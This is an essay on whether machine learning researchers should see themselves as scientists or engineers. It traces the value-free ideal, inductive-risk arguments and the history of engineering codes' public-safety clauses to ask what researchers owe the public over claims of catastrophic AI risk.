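# Scientist or engineer: how machine learning researchers see themselves and what they owe the public over catastrophic risk

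## Why machine learning falls between science and engineering

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs that improve at a task by training on data instead of following handwritten rules. The term "machine learning researcher" covers anyone who develops or studies these systems or their methods, in a university or a company, whatever their job title. Some of these researchers think of themselves as scientists, some as engineers, and many have never had to choose. The choice begins to matter when someone claims that the systems could kill a great many people, because scientists and engineers have inherited different ideas about how to respond to such a claim.

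Suppose a machine learning researcher has trained a model that works well and has booked computing time to train a bigger one next month. Then she reads a claim that models of this kind could cause a catastrophe. If she thinks of herself as a scientist, she will first ask whether the claim is true, what evidence bears on it, and whether anyone has tried to disprove it. She may well conclude that nobody knows yet, which is a respectable conclusion for a scientist.

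A machine learning researcher who thinks of herself as an engineer will first ask whether it is safe to go on. She can't leave the answer at "nobody knows yet", because next month she must decide whether to start a bigger training run, and if she starts it without knowing, she is in effect treating it as safe.

The scientist and the engineer differ only in the question they ask first. An engineer needs facts about the model before she can judge its safety, and a scientist who became convinced of the danger would be unlikely to ignore it. Still, the first question affects how much evidence a researcher asks for, and from whom.

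### Aim, product and test of success

People usually distinguish science from engineering by aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, science raises questions about what to believe, while technology raises questions about what to do. Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, held in 1969 that scientists are concerned with how things are and engineers with how they ought to be. So scientists produce explanations and predictions, while engineers produce artefacts, or situations that people control with artefacts.

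Science and engineering also have different tests of success. Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist at Karlsruhe, summarized each test as a question in the letter *Toolsmithism and Science*: "Do we understand more?" for science and "Is it really useful?" for engineering.

A more practical way to tell science from engineering is to look at what people change when a test goes badly. When an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, the scientist revises the hypothesis. When a program fails a test, the programmer revises the program and leaves the specification alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. By that standard, a machine learning researcher might do both engineering and science in one afternoon. She is doing engineering if she responds to a poor benchmark score by adjusting the model until the score rises, and science if she responds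 by revising her account of what the model had learned.

Almost any ordinary piece of machine learning research mixes science and engineering. One chapter of a Toronto doctoral thesis, Creager's *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay off. Such programs need a lot of experience but sometimes have only a fixed set of recordings. Creager's remedy relies on the fact that objects often don't affect one another. In a simulated game of Pong, for example, the far paddle has no effect on the ball while the ball is in mid-air. The method can therefore cut the paddle's movement out of one recording and splice it into another, creating a third recording of something that never happened but could have. The method is an artefact that anyone with a similar shortage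 of data can use.

Creager then trained the same learning program on up to 250,000 recorded samples, with and without the spliced material, and repeated the comparison with ten random starting points. Splicing helped about as much as doubling the real data. But five parts spliced to one part real did slightly worse than three to one, because the mixture had drifted away from the situations the program was meant to handle. This is a finding about learning that would interest someone who had no use for the tool.

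Creager also proves in the chapter that a learner needs far fewer samples to model a large scene if the scene splits into separate causal mechanisms within local regions. Modeling the whole scene as one block takes a number of samples that grows with |S|²|A|, where |S| is the number of possible states and |A| the number of possible actions. With k mechanisms in each of m regions, the number grows with mk²(|S|²|A|/m²)^(1/k), leaving aside a logarithmic factor common to both.

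The chapter is engineering in its stated aim, which is to make learning programs more reliable, but the measurement and the theorem would still hold if nobody used the tool. In the thesis's conclusion, Creager asks whether machine learning is "a scientific or engineering discipline" and lists the question among the field's contradictions. Creager observes that many people who worry about harm would like it to become more of an engineering discipline, with standard documentation for datasets and models. Meanwhile, commercial pressure is strongest around the systems that are hardest to characterise.

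Machine learning researchers also build systems well before they can explain them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that people still train neural networks, the layered models behind most current systems, by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They expect a proper theory and urge other researchers to work towards it "as scientists". Their precedents are the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped to prompt it, and the aeroplane, which did the same for aerodynamics. In both cases the public relied on the machines before the theory was complete, much as users of language models do now.

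### The older dispute over computing

Computer scientists were arguing about this decades ago. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon received the 1975 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their award lecture, printed the next year, called computer science "an empirical discipline" in which each new machine or program is an experiment that "poses a question to nature". Newell and Simon granted that people also build computers to serve society, but said that as basic scientists they built them to discover phenomena. They complained that society kept losing sight of this purpose.

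Their main example was their own hypothesis that a machine that stores symbols and operates on structures made of them has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out on analysis to be such a machine. They insisted that this could be false and that only empirical evidence could settle it.

Newell and Simon argued that nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a failed theorem prover to show that it fails, because programs are not black boxes and a look inside after a few runs reveals the flaw. Looking inside a large neural network reveals very little, so researchers can no longer learn as much from a single trial. They can measure every weight, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues stress, but the parts interact in ways too complex to work out from those measurements. Running a modern model is often the only way to learn what it does, which makes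 the description "experiment" fit modern models rather better than it fit the programs of 1975.

Frederick Brooks (1996) took the opposite side in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, a lecture accepting an award named after Newell. His university department had called itself "computer science", following Newell and Simon as he remembered it, and he thought this was a mistake. He distinguished scientists from engineers by their purpose, since a physicist may spend most of her time building apparatus and a spacecraft engineer may spend most of his studying materials: "The scientist builds in order to study; the engineer studies in order to build." By that test, he concluded, computer scientists are engineers, and more exactly toolsmiths, who succeed only when the users of their tools succeed.

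Brooks thought that calling computing a science did damage. He argued that a new fact is an achievement in science but novelty alone has no merit in design, so people who mistake themselves for scientists keep publishing new algorithms without asking whether anyone needs them. He also suspected that people used the name to gain status. Tedre (2009), in *Computing as Engineering*, likewise notes that people often consider computing's engineering tradition useful but lacking in intellectual depth.

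Brooks's test, however, covers only the people who use a tool. He said a successful swordsmith is one "whose clients die of old age", which leaves out the people harmed by the swords. An engineer can serve her users perfectly and still endanger everyone else, so the toolsmith ideal does not by itself include a duty to the public.

In a letter replying to Brooks, Prechelt agreed with most of the lecture but objected to putting a whole discipline in one category. He argued that the distinction applies to particular people at a particular time, and that the trouble came from people who "work like engineers but consider themselves scientists" and then hold themselves to neither standard. The wider debate is still open, and the view that computer science is a branch of mathematics remains a third position. Eden (2007) concluded that the positions stem from different sets of received beliefs within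 the discipline, which would explain why argument has changed so few minds. Prechelt's answer seems the best available for machine learning. Creager's chapter would fit badly in any one category, but readers can usually tell which standard each part has to meet.

### The work, the self-image and the duty

Prechelt's complaint depends on the distinction between the work people do and their self-conception, which is the kind of worker they believe they are. Researchers who study professions treat a self-conception as something people maintain through effort. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals in the Generative AI Era* (2026) defines "identity work" as the activities through which people form, repair, revise or reject their "self-meanings".

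Researchers do not always see themselves as their jobs would suggest. In *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) interviewed twelve machine learning researchers in universities and companies. One, employed at a start-up, did not identify as a computer scientist or an engineer and told Work, "I really do see myself as a scientist." Another, also in industry, hoped never to become someone who cares about user experiences, which is nearly the opposite of what Brooks prescribed. Work presents this remark as a sign of tension between the speaker's commitment to science and the corporate setting. Work recruited the twelve through one another's recommendations and did not claim that they represent the field. The interviews do show that a company employee can identify as a scientist, though not always comfortably.

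What researchers owe other people is a separate question from how they see themselves. A surgeon who thinks of himself as an artist owes his patients exactly what other surgeons owe theirs. Similarly, the duties that arise from the effects of a researcher's work are the same whether she calls herself a scientist or an engineer, though how she sees herself influences which duties she notices.

People nevertheless infer what machine learning researchers are, and what they owe the public, from the kind of field it is, although each inference needs its own argument. Some reason that machine learning is a science, so they are scientists, so their job is to find things out and somebody else can decide what to do about them. The last step relies on the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether to accept a scientific claim. Others reason that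 they build artefacts, so they are engineers, so they are bound by the paramountcy clause, the rule in engineering codes that public safety, health and welfare come before all other duties.

A code of ethics is a professional body's written statement of the duties its members owe to the public, clients, employers and colleagues. In *Making a Positive Impact*, the ACM describes its code as a "social contract" among its members, who agree to it each time they renew their membership. Teachers have used the code to instruct students, practitioners have used it to help them make decisions, and the public has used it to judge how professionals behave. Since 1992 the ACM has put education ahead of policing, and it warns members not to expect the code to provide an algorithm for solving dilemmas.

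The contract binds only researchers who join a professional body, so one who feels like an engineer but belongs to no such body has agreed to nothing. If the researcher with the new model belongs to the ACM, she has accepted its code even if she regards herself as a pure scientist. The ACM itself does not choose between science and engineering, and describes its purpose as advancing computing "as a Science & Profession".

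### What counts as a catastrophic-risk claim

A catastrophic-risk claim is a claim that AI systems could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A warning that a hiring program discriminates, or that chatbots spread falsehoods, may be better supported and more urgent, but it counts as a catastrophic-risk claim only if someone connects it to one of those outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand is making a catastrophic-risk claim just as much as someone who thinks extinction is likely.

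The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. As quoted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was kept short to open up discussion.

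The sentence was easy to sign because it is short, but its brevity also makes it hard to use. It combines a factual assumption, that AI poses some risk of extinction worth worrying about, with a judgement about what governments and others should prioritise. It gives no probability, date or mechanism for extinction, so it doesn't help a researcher work out whether the assumption is true. It also doesn't specify which systems are dangerous or what would make one safe enough, so it doesn't help her decide whether to start next month's training run.

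The Center presented the statement as a warning from "Top AI Scientists" and counted among them the people behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and every version of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. Brooks would probably have called many of them engineers.

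## The researcher as scientist: knowledge free of value judgements, and its critics

Researchers who call themselves scientists inherit the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political convictions should not affect how they assess evidence. The sociologist Max Weber made the most famous defence of this ideal in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in 1917. He agreed with Tolstoy that we can't learn from science what we should do or how we should live. A scientist can tell people which means would achieve the end they want and what side effects those means would have, but they must decide for themselves whether the end is worth the side effects. Weber objected to professors who preached politics in the lecture room, because the students had to listen and could not answer back.

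Weber accepted that scientists have values. He said that they assume their results are worth knowing, and that no experiment can prove this. He also demanded intellectual integrity, and thought a good teacher's first task was to make students face facts inconvenient for their own party.

Later philosophers made the ideal more precise by distinguishing two kinds of value. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute one such version to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In this version, scientists should rely on epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, because these help them find the truth. They should exclude non-epistemic values, such as moral and political ones, because these are subjective.

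*In defence of the value free ideal*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), bases the ideal on democracy and personal autonomy. In a democracy, legitimate institutions choose the common goals. If scientists let their moral views influence their findings, a few experts would be choosing some of those goals for everyone. Similarly, a patient considering a treatment wants to know what it does so that he can decide by his own values, not the chemist's. Betz's reasons have some force in machine learning, because few outsiders can check what a researcher reports about a large model. Most have to trust that she would have reported the same result if she had been hoping for the opposite one.

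### Impartiality, neutrality and autonomy

In *Is Science Value Free?* (1999), the philosopher Hugh Lacey separated three claims that people often conflate when they call science value-free. Impartiality means that scientists should accept claims on the basis of evidence and epistemic values, regardless of who gains or loses from the result. Neutrality means that scientific results should be equally useful to people of every moral and political outlook. Autonomy means that scientists should choose their own questions, free from outside pressure.

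Lacey defended impartiality but doubted that modern science is neutral or autonomous. Agricultural scientists, for instance, could measure the yield of a patented seed impartially, while their work benefits the company that sells it far more than a farmer who can't afford it.

Strictly speaking, the value-free ideal requires only impartiality. Weber and Betz were concerned with how scientists justify their findings, so someone can agree with them and still think that research mostly serves the rich, or that governments should have more say in what scientists study.

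The ideal of value-free knowledge doesn't excuse anyone from responsibility for how research is used. A chemist who impartially measures the toxicity of a new nerve agent and then posts the recipe online has still done something terrible.

Suppose a machine learning researcher has scheduled a bigger training run for next month. "I only establish the facts" would be a good answer if someone accused her of slanting her results, but not if someone accused her of building something dangerous. If she thinks other people are responsible for the consequences, she needs a further argument, and she might start by checking whether anyone else is dealing with them.

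### What the ideal demands

Impartiality is still demanding. A scientist who accepts it must report her results honestly, including those that embarrass her employer or her cause, and say how uncertain they are. She must publish enough detail for critics to find her mistakes, and listen to critics whose politics she dislikes. If she accepts Betz's argument from democracy, she must also leave policy to people with a mandate to make it.

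Researchers can be tempted to break these rules by either exaggerating or dismissing catastrophic risk, and by the standard of the ideal both are the same mistake. One who fears extinction may overstate its probability to get attention, while another whose career depends on larger models may call the idea science fiction without looking into it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to treat catastrophic risks impartially. It is the second edition of a survey that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, and it covers loss of control among other risks. Over 100 experts contributed or gave guidance. The report states that it "does not make specific policy recommendations". An advisory panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave technical feedback and also endorses no policy.

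Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The researchers describe both errors and leave governments to decide which is worse, much as Weber thought scientists should.

Their account of biological weapons also separates findings from decisions. In 2025 several companies tested new models before release and found that they could not rule out the models giving novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. The companies then decided to release the models with extra safeguards. Someone could accept the finding and still think the decision reckless or overcautious.

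The writers did make value judgements about what to cover. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Scientists can choose a question on the basis of their values and still answer it impartially.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Max Weber would have seen no contradiction, since he expected scientists to have political convictions and argue for them as citizens. He would probably have disliked the Center's description of the statement as a warning from "Top AI Scientists", because it lends the authority of science to a judgement about priorities.

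Even members of a body set up to supply evidence can easily move from factual claims to value judgements. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a United Nations panel published its first assessment in July 2026 to give member states a shared evidence base. In the accompanying press release, Bengio, a co-chair, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a claim about the state of knowledge, and other scientists can dispute it with evidence. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks were "too high", a judgement that depends on how much risk one considers acceptable.

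### Rudner, Jeffrey and the acceptance of hypotheses

The most influential objection to the ideal is that scientists can't keep to it even when they are only assessing evidence. It depends on inductive risk, which is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the harm that follows from each kind of error. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker objections. Scientists do use values when they choose a problem, but defenders of the ideal can reply that this happens before the science starts. Scientists also have biases, but defenders can call these faults and try to reduce them. Rudner's own argument is about the moment of accepting a hypothesis:

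1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, morally, to be mistaken.
5. So scientists make moral judgements as part of their job.

Rudner's examples came mostly from factories. We would want to be much surer that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Statisticians make such choices openly when they pick a significance level, which fixes how often a test will raise a false alarm. Rudner quoted a textbook passage that listed the usual levels, such as 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and described them as having "nothing sacred" about them.

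Rudner also raised the case of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to satisfy themselves before the first atomic explosion that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know what probability of safety they had required, why they had thought it high enough, and whether anyone had asked the question in those terms at all.

Three years later the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted the reasoning but rejected its first premise. He argued that if accepting hypotheses would require moral judgements, scientists should not accept them. They should instead report how probable each hypothesis is given the evidence and let other people decide what to do.

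Jeffrey's reason was that people may use one finding for many purposes. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it probable that the whole batch is free of live virus. A doctor inoculating children needs more certainty than a vet inoculating pet monkeys. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, she will serve one of them badly. Adopting the strictest standard anyone might need doesn't solve the problem, because it would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. If she instead reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can use it equally well.

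To show how someone could use a probability, Jeffrey gave the example of a skater who is four times as confident that the ice will hold as that it will break. If an afternoon's skating would be exactly as good as a soaking would be bad, and each counts as 1, she weighs 4 × 1 for skating against 1 × 1 for staying off the ice, and should skate. If the water were deep and falling in were 100 times as bad, she would weigh 4 × 1 against 1 × 100, and should stay on the bank. Her confidence in the ice is the same in both cases, so a scientist could have supplied it without knowing how deep the water was.

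The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed that when nobody can justify a probability, one should choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general policy, because it amounts to treating nature as a malevolent opponent. But he granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, and said that an account of when it is wise was missing.

Rudner had already answered the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. She could be wrong about that too, so she must again decide whether her evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and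 admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching a probability to them. But he maintained that none of this could justify the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

Jeffrey seems right that no single decision to accept or reject a hypothesis could suit everyone who will rely on it, especially when the hypothesis is a general claim such as "advanced AI is dangerous". He is also right that having a degree of confidence differs from accepting a hypothesis about what that degree is. A skater can be fairly confident that the ice will hold without ever asking herself how confident she is.

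But a scientist who advises other people has to write down a number, and she must first decide whether she has checked it enough. Whether further checking is worth the time depends on what people will do with the number. So Rudner's answer applies to published probabilities, though not to a scientist's private degrees of belief, and a government can use only what is published.

### Douglas on evidence and negligence

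The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument around 2000. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she recalls that earlier philosophers had separated the discovery of a claim from its justification so that only reason and evidence would justify it. Her main example, as Betz recounts it, was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Scientists had to choose a significance level, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume a safe dose exists. Regulators would shut down useful industries if scientists wrongly declared dioxins dangerous, and the public would go on being exposed if they wrongly declared them harmless.

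Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when the evidence leaves a choice open. Betz points out that they could, at least in principle, by rolling a die. Douglas's argument is harder to evade, because she holds that scientists *ought* to make such judgements, since it would be irresponsible to choose at random or by habit when people's health depends on the choice.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that scientists assessing evidence must not treat a value as a reason to accept a claim, which she called a direct role for values. She allowed values an indirect role at every stage of research, where they help scientists decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given what would follow from a mistake.

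Suppose a researcher rejects a catastrophic-risk claim because accepting it would mean giving up her training run. Her own interests then play a direct role in her conclusion, which Douglas and Weber would both call a corruption of science. Suppose instead that she won't call the new model harmless until she has run more tests, because people might die if she were wrong. Her concern for those people then plays an indirect role, and her conclusion still depends on the test results. How large the harm must be to justify acting on a given probability is a separate calculation.

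Douglas's distinction is logically sound, but researchers could abuse it. A researcher who dislikes a conclusion can keep demanding more evidence for it, and others can't easily tell whether she is weighing the consequences of error or protecting her job. She can make abuse harder by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy her and which errors she is trying to avoid. Rudner proposed something similar in 1953, when he argued that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make.

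Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, treats freedom from values as at best one criterion of objectivity, or one means to it. Some fear that science would lose its objectivity if values played any role in it, but on this view scientists could admit some values and remain objective.

Douglas derived the duty to consider error from everyone's ordinary moral duty not to be reckless or negligent, and saw no reason to exempt scientists. A driver is reckless if he knows he is creating an unreasonable risk and carries on, and negligent if he doesn't know but should. The standard is what a reasonable person in the same position would foresee, so a scientist doesn't have to predict consequences that nobody in her field could have predicted. She could pass the duty to someone else, but that person would have to watch her work closely and overrule her when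 necessary, and few scientists want that.

I think this is the strongest part of Douglas's case. It concerns what scientists do and fail to do, so it holds even if they can weigh evidence without making any value judgements.

### How far hedging can go

Betz replies that scientists need not run the risks Douglas describes. Scientists asked whether dioxins cause cancer can report a range instead of answering yes or no, or they can repeat the analysis with several models and significance levels and publish all the results. If they know very little, they can say that an outcome is consistent with current knowledge, or that they have not been able to rule it out.

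Betz takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge and says authors should claim no more than their state supports. In the poorest state, scientists barely understand a process and should say so. With more knowledge, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and at best a full probability distribution.

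Douglas had anticipated this reply, arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so the scientist must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as certain as the facts everyone relies on, for example that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. Those facts could in theory be false, but no sensible decision depends on that possibility.

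Betz is right that such statements exist, and a scientist who made only these would escape the argument from inductive risk. But she would often be of little use. With each hedge, she is less likely to be wrong but tells people less, and how much she should hedge depends on what they stand to lose. Betz mentions the related criticism that heavily hedged advice leads to worse decisions, or that policymakers ignore it. He finds little detailed evidence for this but thinks it deserves investigation.

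A scientist also has to choose which hedged statement to make. "Nobody can rule out that the next model will cause a catastrophe" and "nobody has shown that the next model will cause a catastrophe" could both be true beyond reasonable doubt, but a minister who heard only the first would form a very different impression from one who heard only the second. The scientist can reduce the problem by stating both, but she can't state everything, and what she puts first will affect the minister's impression.

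In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but reaches the similar conclusion that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments must make value judgements.

Another defence came from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to shared standards of inference. These standards determine how cautious to be, so no individual has to consult her own morals. Shared standards do protect the public from individual whims, but a community that required the same level of confidence for vaccines and belt buckles would itself be making a bad moral choice.

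Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's answer using recent theories of rational belief, and argues that letting values in through inductive risk conflicts with principles of scientific ethics. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, object that Douglas mistakes what sort of ideal value freedom is. If it is an ideal for getting at the truth, then sometimes having a moral reason to depart from it doesn't refute it, just as having a good reason to lie doesn't refute the ideal of honesty. This is a fair defence, but it means accepting that a scientist may sometimes have good reason to depart from the ideal.

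In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) takes a middle position that fits the arguments best. He states the ideal as a norm that scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements "as much as possible". He concludes that inductive risk reveals cases in which scientists should make such judgements, but does not show that a perfect scientist must make them. A public statement about whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe looks like a case in which scientists should.

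### Values in machine learning research

Philosophers and computer scientists have applied these arguments to machine learning, though mostly to harms much smaller than extinction. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) examines the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Accounts of that rise usually start with the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. The best error rate in the two previous years had been 25.8 per cent. In 2012 the only deep learning entry got 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly every entrant used deep learning.

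Dotan and Milli ask why this result changed the field when earlier ones had not. A Swiss team had won four computer vision competitions with deep learning in the previous sixteen months. Part of their answer is the size of ImageNet, whose 2010 competition used about 1.46 million images, while its main rival used fewer than 20,000. Researchers who took ImageNet as the test of progress also adopted the view that progress should be measured where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. The computing power used for leading results had been doubling every two years, and after 2012 it doubled about every three and a half months.

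They argue that measuring progress in this way favours some values over others. It gives power to companies that can afford the hardware, rewards the mass collection of personal data, and uses a great deal of energy. Researchers who cared more about privacy, or about being able to interpret a model, could reasonably have judged that a different method was ahead.

The argument succeeds against neutrality and autonomy in Lacey's sense, but not against impartiality, because the error rate was 16.4 per cent whatever anyone valued. The claim that "deep learning is better", however, depends on what one wants from a method. This matters for catastrophic risk because a field that ranks models by accuracy will tend to build accurate ones, whether or not anybody can predict what they will do.

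In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that measurement involves value judgements. They compare IQ tests with benchmarks, which are sets of data with a way of scoring performance on them. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, because it both describes and praises people. Psychologists tried to avoid this problem by defining general intelligence statistically, as whatever explains why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, and that choice reflects a view about which abilities matter.

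This is a version of an objection that Betz left open, and it succeeds within limits. "Safe", "dangerous" and "under control" are thick concepts too, so a researcher who designs a test for dangerous capabilities has to decide what counts as dangerous. Once she has published her definition, a model's score is a matter of fact. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves allow for a limited form of value neutrality.

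*From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) makes the argument most relevant to what researchers owe the public. Researchers are usually far from the people their methods harm, which makes it hard to hold them responsible, so Kou proposes holding them accountable for what they claim. Besides reporting performance, many papers make what Kou calls social claims, such as that a method will save work or make decisions fairer, often with little evidence. People who adopt a method tend to rely on these claims because they can't interpret the performance scores.

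Kou uses invented cases to show that a second team may confirm a study's performance claim but not its social claim, or the reverse. Suppose a team reports that its program detects misinformation with 95 per cent accuracy and reduces the workload of human moderators. A second team gets only 85 per cent accuracy, but finds that the moderators do have less work. In another case, a second team confirms that a program for student admissions is equally accurate across racial groups, yet using it may not make admissions any fairer.

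Kou separates accountability from blame. Researchers who made unsupported claims when everyone did may not deserve blame, but they should still correct those claims and do better. Kou answers the worry that this brings values into science with Douglas's argument that social considerations don't count as evidence and only raise the amount of evidence a claim needs.

Kou's main argument succeeds, and even a strict defender of the value-free ideal could accept it, because a scientist who announces a benefit she hasn't tested has already broken the rule of going by the evidence. But social considerations don't always raise the standard of evidence. They raise it for the claim that a model is safe, because a mistake could kill people. The same concern is a reason to require less evidence before warning that a model may be dangerous.

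Kou's argument also covers only the claims that researchers choose to make. A researcher who trains a powerful model, publishes an accurate benchmark score and never mentions danger has made no social claim. She may still have been negligent in Douglas's sense, if a reasonable researcher in her place would have looked for the danger before training the model.

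## The researcher as engineer: public welfare first, from engineering codes to the 2018 ACM Code

A researcher who trains a powerful model and reports its scores accurately has followed the rules of impartial science, even if she never mentions danger. Engineers must also put public safety first, so a civil engineer who reported a bridge's length accurately but didn't mention a crack in it would be in serious trouble with her professional body. American civil engineers didn't add this rule to their code until 1976.

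### How public safety became the first duty

In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a rule that it was unprofessional for engineers to carry on with work after their employers had overruled them on serious risks to life and property. Hoke (2007), the society's present-day general counsel, writes that the board refused. Most of the leadership believed that no respectable engineer would let business override his concern for the public, so they saw the rule as unnecessary at best and insulting at worst. The board declared it "inexpedient" to instruct members in their private professional duties. Pfatteicher records in *Depending on Character* that members kept rejecting proposals for a code until the society was sixty years old.

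Early engineering codes dealt mostly with business. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, describe the code that American electrical engineers adopted in 1912. It made protecting the interests of a client or employer the engineer's first professional obligation. The engineer owed the public little more than helping people understand engineering correctly and discouraging exaggerated statements about it.

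ASCE followed in 1914 with six rules. Members had to serve clients faithfully, and they could not slander, supplant or underbid one another, review a colleague's work without his knowledge, or advertise boastfully. None of the rules mentioned the public. *New Look at the Code of Ethics* calls the code a virtual copy of one the Institution of Civil Engineers in London had adopted two years earlier. Hoke traces the code to the board's belief that civil engineers needed one to keep their standing beside doctors and lawyers. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, who wrote the computing profession's 1992 code, observe that professional associations have historically used codes to establish their status or to convince the public that they can regulate themselves.

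Engineering codes came to include public safety gradually. In 1947 all eight major American engineering organisations adopted or assented to a common code, though several later went back to their own. By 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had a canon requiring an engineer to guard against dangers to "life, limb or property" on work for which he was responsible. The canon did not specify what he should do if this meant defying his client.

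ASCE settled that question in the 1970s, partly by accident. The US Department of Justice had objected that the society's ban on competing over price broke antitrust law, and after removing the ban the society set up committees to review the rest of its code. Hoke (2011) recounts that the reviewers found no mention of public welfare, which they took to be an engineer's primary concern. Scandals had also shaken public confidence in engineers, the worst being the resignation of Vice President Spiro Agnew during an investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract. In September 1976 the board approved a new code whose first canon, the paramountcy clause, required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". It did so despite complaints from the society's own conduct committee that the code was full of ambiguous phrases and would be hard to enforce. Engineers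 still had to be faithful agents of their clients, but in a later comparison ASCE (2014) points out that the wording now prevents this loyalty from conflicting with public safety.

Engineers adopted the rule of putting public welfare first at about the time the government stopped them fixing prices, so a cynic might doubt their motives. NSPE defended its ban on competitive bidding all the way to the Supreme Court. As NSPE (2026) recalls, it argued that the ban protected the public because engineers who competed on price would cut corners. The Court rejected this argument in 1978. A profession can invoke public safety to protect its own income, so outsiders are right to check its claims. But putting public welfare first might still be a good rule, whatever prompted engineers to adopt it.

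NSPE's first canon today is the one ASCE adopted in 1976, and NSPE adds a procedure. If somebody overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". This is milder than Leverich's proposal, which called for her to stop work. She must also withdraw from a project if the client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards.

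The 1979 code of the IEEE, the electrical and electronics engineers' society, lacked the word "paramount" but gave the public's protection much the same priority. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that its drafters made members' duties to employers subject to the rest of the code and placed no such limit on the duty to protect the public. By 2018 the code included the words "hold paramount".

The Institution of Civil Engineers in London made the most recent revision. Its trustees approved a new code in March 2026, and the institution announced it on 17 April (ICE, 2026). The rules require members to have "full regard for the public interest", particularly health and safety, and for the wellbeing of future generations. The word "paramount" does not appear, and members must now have "full regard" for the environment too, so the rules themselves do not rank safety first. Elsewhere, however, ICE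 has described an "overriding responsibility to the public good".

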